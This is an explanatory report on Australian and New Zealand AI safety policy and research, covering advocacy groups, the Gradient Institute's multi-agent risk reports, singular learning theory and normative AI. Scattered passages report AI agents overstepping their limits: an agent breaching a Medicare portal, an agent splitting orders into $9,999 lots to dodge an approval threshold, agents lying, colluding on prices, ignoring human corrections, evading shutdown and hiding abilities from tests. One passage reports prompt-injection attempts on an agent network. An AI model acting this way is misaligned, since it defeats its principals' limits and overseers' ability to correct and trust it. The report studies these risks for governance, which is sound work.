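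Events have also made it look dated to describe catastrophic risks as far-future. Charlton said in 2026 that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving. The Medicare breach, however, supports both sides. An AI agent acted outside its instructions, as catastrophic-risk advocates fear, but the immediate harm was to privacy, which is a human rights concern.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

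Digital Rights Watch argued that both optimistic and alarming claims about AI help the companies that would profit most from wide adoption and little regulation. A company that warns its product might end the world is also advertising the product's power. The group added that the industry's leaders mostly live outside Australia and hold values that do not always suit the country.

Good Ancestors does not appear to have answered this charge directly, but its 2023 proposals are a fairly good reply because they would be expensive for AI developers. It wanted New South Wales to keep out new frontier models unless their developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely, and to hold developers liable for the harm such behaviour caused.

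The charge is stronger when it concerns evidence, because Good Ancestors relies on developers' own statements. Its 2026 copyright proposal would also give the industry something it wants. Independent testing would partly address the reliance on developers' statements, and this is one reason people on both sides of the dispute support a public institute.

### Where the two sides agree

The Human Technology Institute (2025) welcomed the AISI on the day ministers announced it. Santow drew his reasons from the rights tradition, citing scams, deepfakes and low public trust in AI. He said the lesson of Robodebt was that government should lead in developing and overseeing trustworthy technology. Good Ancestors, by contrast, had wanted the institute mainly to test for dangerous capabilities.

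The Human Rights Commission had proposed a similar office, an AI Safety Commissioner, in 2021. The commissioner would have advised government and business, trained regulators and monitored trends in AI, with particular attention to vulnerable people. In April 2026 the Commission said that the AISI might partly fulfil the proposal. However, the AISI is part of the industry department, whereas the Commission wanted an independent statutory office.

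Both groups have also asked for an AI Act and binding duties on developers. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia signed the May 2026 letter on DNA screening. The two groups still disagree about priorities, but a minister who wanted to regulate AI could draw support from both.

### Two ways to decide what is high-risk

Rights advocates usually judge an AI system by its use, and consider it high-risk if someone uses it to make decisions that seriously affect people. Catastrophic-risk advocates put more weight on what the system can do. In 2023 Good Ancestors asked New South Wales to add a "second axis" to its risk assessments, covering the dangers of a system apart from any particular use.

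A welfare algorithm like Robodebt is plainly high-risk if judged by its use. A test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, would miss it completely, because software that divides a salary by 26 has no such capabilities. The Commission's impact assessment would have covered whether legislation authorised the scheme, a question officials avoided. Officials might also have suppressed an unfavourable assessment, but a requirement to consult the public would have made this harder. A law confined to AI could still exempt simple arithmetic. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee used a broader definition, which covers computer systems that automate all or part of an administrative decision.

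The reverse is true for a general-purpose model that could aid a serious attack. Good Ancestors cited a 2023 study in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four candidate pandemic pathogens to students, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Most people use the same chatbots for harmless work, and an attacker will not declare a different purpose. Rights to an explanation or an appeal don't help either, because there is no decision to appeal and nobody knows who the victims are until the attack.

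In 2024, Digital Rights Watch criticised European Union law for declining to class generative models as high-risk because they have many low-risk uses, although the EU does impose separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models. simplythought's *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia* argued that many of the government's examples of high-risk use were cases of incompetent AI, which would disappear as systems improved. Mistaken identifications may disappear in this way, but more accurate facial recognition is also a better tool for surveillance, and a very capable system could apply an unlawful rule without error.

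Neither approach can replace the other, as the Gradient Institute recognised in its response to the government's 2023 discussion paper. The institute criticised the proposals for handling the risks of particular applications badly and for overlooking the new risks of frontier models.

### The consumer safety priorities of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the government announced five AI consumer safety priorities, a date given in MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026). They cover much of what rights advocates had been asking for, but Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* makes firmer promises on some than on others:

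- Digital duty of care: the government will legislate to make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harms in advance.
- Privacy: it is consulting on a second round of reforms to data protection law.
- Automated decisions: it will develop a framework to regulate their use in federal agencies.
- Consumer law: it will examine options on surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set prices, and on AI agents that shop for people.
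- Workplaces: it will pursue AI safety through an existing forum of government, employers and unions.

Only the duty of care came with a clear commitment to legislate. The framework for automated decisions was still to be developed three years after the Royal Commission recommended one. The list also omitted the right to compensation that Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia sought.

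Rights groups do not appear to have responded to the list in detail, but their statements around that time indicate what they thought was missing. In April, the Human Rights Commission asked for a duty of care covering the design of whole systems. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who works with ADM+S, also called for a duty of care six days before the announcement. Two days later, Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future*, welcomed Albanese's plan for national AI standards but objected that the discussion was mostly about economic growth and strategic advantage. The government's list did not mention human rights. In September, Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) still described Australia as underprepared for the problems AI companies were already causing,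 "let alone those that are to come".

There was reason to doubt that the promises would become law. When the National AI Plan came out, the University of Sydney researcher Rob Nicholls said in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2025) that there was little political appetite for amending laws, even where reform was government policy. Enforcement was also weak. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, said only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions had disclosed that they did so, as freedom of information law already required. A new disclosure duty under the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026 and will also apply to many private companies.

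## The Gradient Institute and the practice of responsible AI

Responsible AI is the practice of building and running AI systems so that they are fair, accountable, reliable and open to scrutiny. It differs from alignment. Robodebt's software, for example, did what officials intended, but the scheme was unfair and very hard to challenge. Responsible AI also goes beyond legal compliance. A manufacturer that lets several AI agents run its purchasing without testing them together may break no law, but it is being careless.

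The Gradient Institute in Sydney is the main Australian nonprofit devoted to the practice of responsible AI. CSIRO's data science arm, Data61, set it up with the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney in December 2018, according to Startup Daily's *Data61, IAG, and University of Sydney launch Gradient Institute* (2018), although the institute dates its founding to 2019. Its co-founders still run it. Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive, came from Data61. Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, had co-founded Ambiata, an analytics company that IAG bought in 2014 (Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*). The institute is a not-for-profit company and registered charity, and it calls IAG and the university its "foundation members". Its staff page, *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, lists only ten people.

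The Gradient Institute divides its time between research, advice and training. Its *2025 Impact Report* counts 45 education sessions that year and more than 4,500 people reached through talks and courses. The institute advised IAG, Australia's largest general insurer, and the Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest bank. Google's philanthropic arm funded training for other charities, and the industry department funded research. The report does not break down the institute's income, so it is unclear how much comes from the companies it advises.

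The institute began with the ethics of fairly ordinary AI systems, such as those that help a business make decisions about its customers. Electronics Online's *New institute to create ethically aware AI* (2018) reported that it would research the subject, train people and publish free software tools. It later turned towards more advanced systems. In November 2023 it accepted a donation for a doctoral student's three-month project on technical AI safety, including the misuse of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023)). By 2025 it was working with the UK's AI Security Institute on ways to detect a model's abilities before they appear in use. It had also written a paper with Good Ancestors as part of its case for an Australian safety institute. It continues its earlier work through a university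 research project on socially responsible insurance, in which IAG is also a partner.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

The Gradient Institute has published free software, the AI Impact Control Panel, to help managers control the ethical and business effects of their AI systems. Managers need this help partly because two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict.

Suppose a bank uses software to decide which loan applicants to refuse. Of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would fail to repay. The bank first asks for equal error rates, so in each group the software refuses 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay. In group A it refuses 40 defaulters and 10 reliable borrowers, so 80% of its refusals are correct. In group B it refuses 16 defaulters and 16 reliable borrowers, so only half are correct.

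The bank might instead decide that a refusal should be equally likely to be correct in both groups. To make 80% of refusals correct in group B while still catching 16 defaulters, the software can refuse only 4 reliable borrowers, or 5% of the reliable borrowers in that group. It refuses 20% of the reliable borrowers in group A, so they are now four times as likely to miss out on a loan.

The cause is the difference in default rates. If *p* is the share of a group that would default, *c* the share of defaulters the software catches, and *v* the share of refusals that are correct, then the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly refuses is:

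*c* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

When *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the answer must also differ, unless the software never refuses a reliable borrower. Better programming can shrink the gap but will rarely close it. Someone at the bank has to choose which unfairness matters more and be able to defend that choice.

The institute's advice to organisations is mostly about making sure that somebody does. In July 2025 the government's National AI Centre engaged it to help write the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the government released that October. The guidance sets out six practices for governing AI, and comes with a template for an AI policy, a screening tool and a register for recording AI systems. Screening and recording its systems would make the bank more likely to notice that it has to choose a measure, though the guidance doesn't specify which one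 to use.

The Gradient Institute says it shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote in the PDF of its *2025 Impact Report*, this counts any guide from the industry department between 2019 and 2025 that was "co-written or influenced" by the institute, which could mean anything from drafting a document to commenting on it.

### Multi-agent risk

The institute's most detailed safety work is on multi-agent risk, meaning failures that arise when AI agents interact, even if each works as intended alone. An agent here is a large language model connected to software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, carry it out and observe the result.

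The industry department funded two reports on the subject. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, dealt with agents that a single organisation controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, went on to agents that meet across organisations, and the department published their work as the AISI's first publication. The 2026 report distinguishes three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

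- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations control their own agents but accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do.
- Open environments: agents meet on the public internet, where nobody sets rules for all of them.

A company that uses an AI agent to buy supplies could find itself in any of the three.

### A purchasing agent inside one company

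In one of the 2025 report's examples, a manufacturer uses one agent to forecast demand, another to buy materials, and others to plan production and arrange transport. The forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders, while the production and transport agents book overtime shifts and a fleet of trucks. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions of dollars.

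Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. They describe five other ways in which a company's own agents can fail together:

- Communication failure: an engineering agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a publicity agent tells residents that their power is back to normal.
- Monoculture collapse: five fraud-detection agents all miss the same scam because they are built on the same model.
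- Conformity bias: agents in a discussion adopt the first confident opinion and reinforce it.
- Deficient theory of mind: one agent orders extra stock for a craze while another raises the price so far that nobody buys it, because neither anticipates what the other will do.
- Mixed motives: one agent has the goal of keeping goods in stock and another of saving cash. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999.

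The 2025 report recommends testing in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated copy of the system, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and then full use with monitoring. For the manufacturer, testers would deliberately enter the mistaken figure of 105,000 and measure how much money the other agents commit because of it. They would also measure how long a manager takes to trace the problem to the chart.

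Because simulations are simpler than real life, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the testers choose a factor of five, the company should plan for a 10% failure rate. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement, and no factor helps with a failure that never occurred in the simulation, since its measured rate is zero. That is a good reason to introduce faults deliberately, as Reid and colleagues also recommend.

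In 2026 Reid and colleagues added tests of the human supervisors, in which testers slip known errors into the decisions that staff approve and count how many the staff catch. They also strongly favour having agents exchange structured forms instead of free text. A form would help with a vague word such as "stable", but it would not stop an agent from entering a wrong number. To catch that, the manufacturer would need a separate check that the quantity is plausible.

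These errors can persist even when humans correct them. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents running on models from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, an OpenAI model there invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure.

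### A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent

Now suppose the company sends its purchasing agent into an online marketplace with authority to spend $20,000 on server hardware, and the suppliers there have their own agents. Negotiations last several days, during which a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the supplier may already have set aside the stock, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

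The company can reduce this risk by making its agent check the limit again before it commits, or by requiring a person to approve large purchases. The marketplace can also help by imposing a cooling-off period and defining terms such as "delivery" and "place order", which two companies' agents may interpret differently.

Other risks in this setting come from conflicting interests. An agent might lie about its bargaining position or reveal confidential information. Sellers' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without communicating, because each finds that its rivals match any discount. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% after stations in markets with two or three competitors adopted pricing algorithms, though these algorithms were not language models. A company profits when its agent colludes, so it has little reason to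 look for collusion. The authors therefore want the marketplace to require monitoring and to watch for suspicious price movements itself.

The main recommended test is a joint exercise in which the marketplace would provide an isolated copy of itself and each participant would have to enter its agents. Testers could then deliberately compromise one agent and see whether the attack spreads. Without this, the company can build imitation suppliers to test against, but it would be guessing how the real ones behave.

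This case is still partly hypothetical. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation chooses to enter one of these settings, but they also warn that a supplier could replace its staff with an agent. The buyer would then be in a different setting without having chosen it, and perhaps without knowing.

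### A purchasing agent on the open internet

In the third setting, the purchasing agent looks for suppliers anywhere online. It compares products by connecting to a tool listed in a public directory. The tool might favour certain products or secretly copy the company's data, and there may be nobody responsible for removing it. The agent then finds a supplier whose excellent reviews all come from false identities that the supplier's own agent has created, which is known as a Sybil attack.

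The reports' evidence includes some early observations from real networks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions that would hijack any agent reading them. The site had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could link them to only about 17,000 people.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways for organisations to operate in this setting. A company can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, which is safer but makes the agent less useful. Or it can give the agent more freedom and have it interact mainly through trusted services that verify identities and reputations. Most of these services do not exist yet, so the first option looks much more sensible at present for a purchasing agent that can spend real money.

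In one of the two main tests, testers play a hostile supplier and try to manipulate the agent. In the other, they take the place of the agent's language model and try to break through the limits on what the agent can do. The company has to repeat these tests because they go out of date as other agents change. They can reveal that an agent is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is safe, especially against an opponent that hides its abilities until after the test.

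The most serious risks in the 2026 report also arise in this setting. They include agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and groups of agents that develop abilities none of them has alone. A single company can do little about either risk beyond limiting its own agents, so the report looks to governments and standards bodies for shared identity systems and ways to halt a failure across many platforms.

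### The evidence behind the reports

Both reports are mainly conceptual. They sort existing research into categories, draw on consultations with specialists and use made-up examples to illustrate the problems, but include no original experiments. In 2025 Reid and colleagues acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies worry about their reputations. The 2026 report has more real cases and draws on consultations with ten people about industry practice. It found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, so much of its discussion of federated and open settings is about systems that companies may build later.

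Much of the evidence they cite comes from laboratory tests. One study of more than 350 language models found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that a second agent will catch the first one's mistake. Other studies put agents in simulated fisheries or negotiations, and the 2025 report warns that behaviour in such games may not carry over to real work.

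The reports therefore cannot show how often a purchasing agent will fail or how much any safeguard would reduce the risk, and they do not rank the safeguards by value for money. They are more useful as a checklist of things to test. The institute says that major Australian organisations have already used the first report to draw up governance checklists.

### Whether a paid adviser can be an independent critic

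The institute says it answers only to its mission, "not to commercial or political interests". It points out that it has no shareholders and sells no AI products. It also argues that IAG's grants support its independence, because they let it do research that no client has commissioned.

That argument has some force, but IAG is a founder, major donor and research partner of the institute, and also receives its advice. IAG staff were among the outside reviewers of the 2025 report, as were staff from the Commonwealth Bank. In its impact report, the institute proudly notes that the bank, which it has helped since 2021, came second in a global ranking of responsible AI use. An organisation that presents a client's reputation as its own achievement would find it awkward to criticise that client in public.

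The Gradient Institute describes itself as keeping a "deliberate distance from lobbying", yet it made four formal submissions in its campaign for a safety institute and then wrote the new body's first publication. In its response to the 2023 discussion paper, it criticised the department that funds it. It also kept most of the copyright in the 2026 report, which carries a notice that the findings do not commit the government to any course of action.

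There is little sign that funders changed the conclusions of either report, and practitioners from banks and insurers probably made them more realistic. The greater danger is that an adviser will leave things out. The failures of real AI agents described in the 2026 report all come from overseas companies or public experiments. Australian companies may have had none worth reporting, but an adviser could also learn of failures that it has to keep confidential. The report itself criticises how rarely organisations share such information. The institute is well placed to tell companies how to use AI carefully, but the public will probably have to rely on regulators, journalists and groups such as Digital Rights Watch for criticism of particular Australian companies.

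## Alignment and normative AI research in universities and at CSIRO

While the Gradient Institute mostly advises organisations that use AI, researchers in universities and at CSIRO study more basic questions, such as why a neural network learns one behaviour and not another, or what could justify giving a machine power over people. Two well-known lines of this work developed in Australia: the application of singular learning theory to neural networks at the University of Melbourne, and normative AI at the Australian National University (ANU). The leading researcher in each has since left that university. Much other relevant research is not labelled as safety research.

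### Singular learning theory

Training a neural network adjusts its many internal values, called parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on a set of examples. Two networks can have the same loss and still behave differently on new examples, so passing a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside it. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes which solutions a learning process will favour and how this changes with more data.

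Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at Melbourne, took up the theory as a way to study AI safety. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to safety. Susan Wei, another specialist in the theory, has been an associate professor at Monash University since 2024. Liam Carroll, who wrote his master's thesis under Murfet, works at the Gradient Institute in a post that Timaeus jointly funds, according to the institute's page *Liam Carroll*.

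The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient, λ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explain it with a network whose output depends only on the sum of its two parameters, *u* and *v*. Its excess loss (the amount above the minimum) is (*u* + *v*)². The settings with an excess loss below some small amount ε form a strip of fixed length whose width is proportional to √ε. The strip's area is therefore proportional to ε to the power ½, and λ is that power. If both parameters mattered separately, with an excess loss of *u*² + *v*², the settings would form a disc with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

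The volume of settings within ε of the minimum loss shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as ε approaches zero. If the data determine all *d* parameters of a model, λ is *d*/2, and each direction in which the parameters can change without affecting the loss lowers it. Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) equivalently defines λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss. A solution with a low λ is simple in that it takes little information to describe.

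The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible settings and updates it as data arrive. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the probability around it, apart from a constant that is the same for every solution. The solution with the lowest free energy is therefore the most probable. Watanabe showed that free energy is approximately:

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

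Here *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the loss per data point. The cost of inaccuracy grows in proportion to *n*, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. Suppose one solution is simple, with *L* = 0.5 and λ = 2, and another is more accurate but more complex, with *L* = 0.4 and λ = 10. Using natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Data points | Simple solution | Accurate solution | More probable |
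|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 86.1 | Simple |
| 500 | 262.4 | 262.1 | Almost equal |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 469.1 | Accurate |

With 100 data points, the simple solution is hundreds of billions of times more probable than the accurate one. The accurate solution becomes more probable just before 500. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can matter when *n* is small.

Engineers do not train real networks by Bayesian updating, so researchers have to check whether the same trade-off appears in practice. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 2.65-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next value from a few examples of a linear rule. The training data used a fixed set of rules, so a network could memorise them or learn ridge regression, a general method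 that also works for new rules. With between 16 and 128 rules, the networks first moved towards the general method and later switched to memorising, which was more accurate on the training rules. With 362 or more, they adopted the general method and kept it. The switch to memorising fits the theory well, but it is harder to explain why the networks with more rules kept the general method, because a Bayesian learner would always switch to the more accurate solution eventually.

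Wang and Murfet used the theory in reverse, to choose training data that would make a network learn a particular rule. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. On the omitted strings, a network scores close to 1 if it checks the nesting and close to 0 if it only counts brackets. The 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 0.310.

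The researchers then measured how each training example affected λ for the two solutions. They added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. This raised λ for the nesting solution and barely changed it for counting. They trained another 100 networks, all of which learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.004. A different addition, meant to raise λ for counting, lifted the average score to 0.497, but it did so by lowering λ for both solutions, and much more for nesting.

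This control is impressive because both rules give the same answer on every string the researchers added. A developer who could do the same with a large model could influence its behaviour in situations nobody had tested. But Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance and had networks that followed each one, whereas the developer of a frontier model would seldom know the alternatives.

Model size is another difficulty. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that its methods worked on models with billions of parameters, which had removed its main concerns about whether they were practical. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since tested the theory on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They changed or removed parts of the model to find which ones it used to match brackets, and followed 144 components through 154 stages of training. Changes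 in a component's importance correlated moderately (0.51) with changes in a standard measure of how sharply the loss rises around its parameters. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, and the measure is older and simpler than λ. A count closer to λ did not follow a component's growth after it became part of the bracket-matching mechanism.

They also found that the usual way of estimating λ moves each parameter by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. The estimate may therefore describe a different model from the one under study. The method is feasible at this scale, but it is unclear what it measures there.

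Timaeus has also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on whether λ could help tell whether a model has memorised the answers to a safety test or learned the underlying skill. This use seems more realistic in the near term than steering a frontier model, but it also depends on reliable estimates of λ.

### Marcus Hutter's universal agents

Murfet, Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson organised a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety at the University of Sydney in November and December 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* records that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to the field but had no clear way to start. The speakers included Chris Olah, who leads research at Anthropic on how models work internally, and Marcus Hutter, whom the institute listed under both ANU and Google DeepMind.

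Hutter's theory describes an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, discards those that conflict with its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest. Shorter programs receive more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. No real computer could run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. AIXI is useful for safety research because it is defined precisely enough for mathematicians to prove what a supremely capable agent would do, including whether it would tamper with the source of its reward. The theory takes the reward as given, so it does not address the alignment problem of choosing a reward that matches what people want.

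### Normative AI and the MINT Lab

Normative AI is research in philosophy and computing on which values and rules should govern AI systems and the power they exercise. The philosopher Seth Lazar founded its main Australian group, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which opened at ANU in April 2022. According to the lab, it moved to Johns Hopkins University in the United States in January 2025, but Lazar stayed at ANU longer. Southwood (2026), in *Thursday Seminar, June 11th*, invited ANU philosophers to Lazar's farewell in June 2026, after Lazar's 15 years there. Lazar is now a professor at Johns Hopkins, and the lab still lists him as a professor at ANU too. Its affiliates include Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall.

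In his early work on AI, Lazar argues that when people exercise power through AI, it matters how they do so and who they are, as well as whether their ends are good. Robodebt, for example, had a reasonable aim, the recovery of genuine overpayments, but an unlawful method. Even if a social media company's ranking software shows people things that are good for them, nobody chose the company to decide what millions of citizens see.

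On this view, those who govern through AI owe the public an explanation, because citizens cannot otherwise judge whether that power is legitimate. Researchers connected with the lab do not all agree on how far this duty extends. In *No Right to an Explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg challenge the common belief that each individual has a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Digital Rights Watch asked the Senate for that right. An agency could publish how its system works without explaining every result, so the disagreement may matter less in practice than it appears to. But publication alone would not have helped a Robodebt recipient find the mistake in a particular debt.

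The lab has recently turned to AI agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that if the dominant internet platforms control people's agents, surveillance will increase and users will be less free to switch to competitors. For example, an online marketplace's shopping agent may favour the sellers that pay the marketplace most. The three researchers want agents that work for the user, which they argue requires wide public access to models and computing power, common technical standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out rivals. Lazar also contributed to a proposal for systems that would trace each agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, much like the shared identity systems that the Gradient Institute recommends.

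Another project concerns moral competence, the ability to recognise and act on the reasons that apply in a situation. The MINT Lab summarises three faults that its researchers found in existing tests of language models:

- The tests rely on ready-made scenarios that point to the morally important facts.
- They score the model's verdict and largely ignore its reasoning.
- They rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information.

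Almost any model will give an acceptable answer if a tester says that an employee stole money and asks whether to report it. A harder test would supply a month of accounts and emails, mention the missing money in passing, and leave out whether the employee had permission to take it. A competent adviser would notice this and ask. The lab's alternative covers five abilities: perception, reasoning, self-knowledge, action and reflection. Even a very good score would show only that a model can reason well about morality, and it may still act badly when pursuing a task as an agent.

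Lazar's work does not belong clearly to either side of the dispute between human rights and catastrophic-risk advocates. In 2023 he co-wrote an article questioning whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority, and he and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that purely technical safety research was inadequate. Two years later, he and his student Tim Dubber argued that autonomous military cyberweapons could plausibly lead to catastrophe. These positions are consistent if the danger comes more from what governments and companies do with AI than from a machine with its own goals.

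### The AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the University of Queensland work on the more practical problem that experts use dozens of incompatible lists of AI risks. Michael Noetel, a psychologist there who also studies public opinion on AI, helped create the AI Risk Repository, a free database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Peter Slattery of MIT led the project, and Alexander Saeri, who had also worked with Good Ancestors, was another co-author.

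The team searched academic databases, followed up references and asked experts to suggest documents that classify AI risks. They copied each risk into the database with its source, then sorted the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. The other taxonomy sorts risks by subject. *The AI risk repository* (2024) divides them into seven domains:

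- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human–computer interaction, including overreliance
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and limitations of AI systems, including misalignment.

The first version contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The database has since grown to 1,725 risks, and the researchers have assigned 1,506 of them (87%) to 24 subdomains. A risk can belong to more than one subdomain. For instance, the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal would fit under both privacy and system failure.

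The main finding in 2024 was that the average existing list covered only about a third of the subdomains, and none covered them all. A department that relied on a single list would therefore probably overlook whole categories of harm. The repository is useful for finding such gaps but much less useful for setting priorities, because the number of entries on a subject measures how often experts have written about it, which may have little to do with how likely or serious the harm is.

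### CSIRO and its partnership with the AISI

CSIRO does its AI research mainly through Data61, and has closer ties to government than any university. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* names CSIRO as a technical partner of the AISI, alongside the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. In July 2026 the Australian Government announced that the AISI had set up research partnerships with CSIRO, "including alignment research". It did not describe the projects, budget or timetable, so the partnerships are hard to assess. The announcement shows that ministers now accept alignment as a proper subject for public research, which the 2023 open letter had asked for in more general terms.

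Data61 also advises on policy. Its research director Liming Zhu represented Australia on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Its privacy researchers worked for a year with the National AI Centre on the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, so they share credit for that document with the Gradient Institute.

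In December 2024, CSIRO and the University of Adelaide opened the Responsible AI Research Centre with support from the South Australian government. CSIRO's *Landmark research centre positions Australia for a safe and responsible AI future* (2024) lists tackling misinformation among the centre's four initial themes. Technology Decisions' *Government invests in responsible AI hub* lists another, AI that can explain its actions and understand cause and effect. These subjects are useful, but they relate more to the reliability of AI products than to loss of control.

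The AISI also supports alignment research overseas through the Alignment Project, a global fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Australia joined when the UK institute announced the fund's first round of grants, which awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Contributing to a global fund is probably a quick way for a small institute to support good work, although the money need not go to Australian researchers.

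### Other Australian universities

A Monash researcher reported on the personal website tuananhbui89 (2024) three years of Department of Defence funding for work on the alignment, safety and robustness of generative models. Chetan Arora, also at Monash, studies how engineers should specify what an AI agent may do. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), he attributed the Medicare breach partly to an agent that had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when the site denied it access. He recommended giving every agent a written boundary that states what it may do alone, what needs human approval and what it must never do. Such a boundary would help investigators after an incident, but it would prevent one only if the software enforced it.

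At Deakin University, Richard Dazeley has worked on agents that pursue several objectives at once. Most reinforcement learning systems combine their objectives into a single score, so a large gain in speed can outweigh a loss of safety. An agent that tracks the two separately can instead keep safety above a minimum level regardless of any gain in speed, though someone still has to choose that level.

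Toby Walsh at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) is better known for public advocacy, especially his campaign against autonomous weapons. Sarah Erfani at the University of Melbourne won a Young Tall Poppy Award in 2025 for research on AI safety assurance (ADM+S Centre, *ADM+S Researcher Sarah Erfani wins Award for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

### New Zealand

New Zealand academics have studied government algorithms and online platforms more than alignment. In 2019 a group centred on the University of Otago, including the philosopher James Maclaurin and the computer scientist Alistair Knott, published a study of how public agencies use AI. One example was a tool the corrections department used to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The group recommended a public register of such algorithms and an independent regulator to oversee them. The New Zealand Law Foundation, a charitable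 trust, paid for the research.

Knott later moved to Victoria University of Wellington. In 2023 he and colleagues in several countries proposed that companies be required to provide a reliable detector for a model's output before releasing the model to the public. A detector would help teachers and election officials identify machine-written text, but the requirement would be hard to enforce against open-weight models. At the University of Auckland, Michael Witbrock's Strong AI Lab has worked on systems that combine machine learning with explicit reasoning, which may be easier for people to check.

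### Funding and the safety label

The Australian Research Council (ARC), which distributes federal grants, funds much of the university work through general schemes in which safety competes with every other subject. Monash University's *Monash leads Australia with over $49m in ARC Discovery Project grants* mentions safer AI alongside sustainable cities and healthy ageing, among 72 projects that shared more than $49 million. Monash University's *Monash data science pioneer receives $3.9M Australian Laureate Fellowship* describes an award to Geoff Webb, worth several times the average of those Discovery grants, for research on how AI systems can interpret a changing world. Better methods could make AI more reliable, but the project is not presented as safety research.

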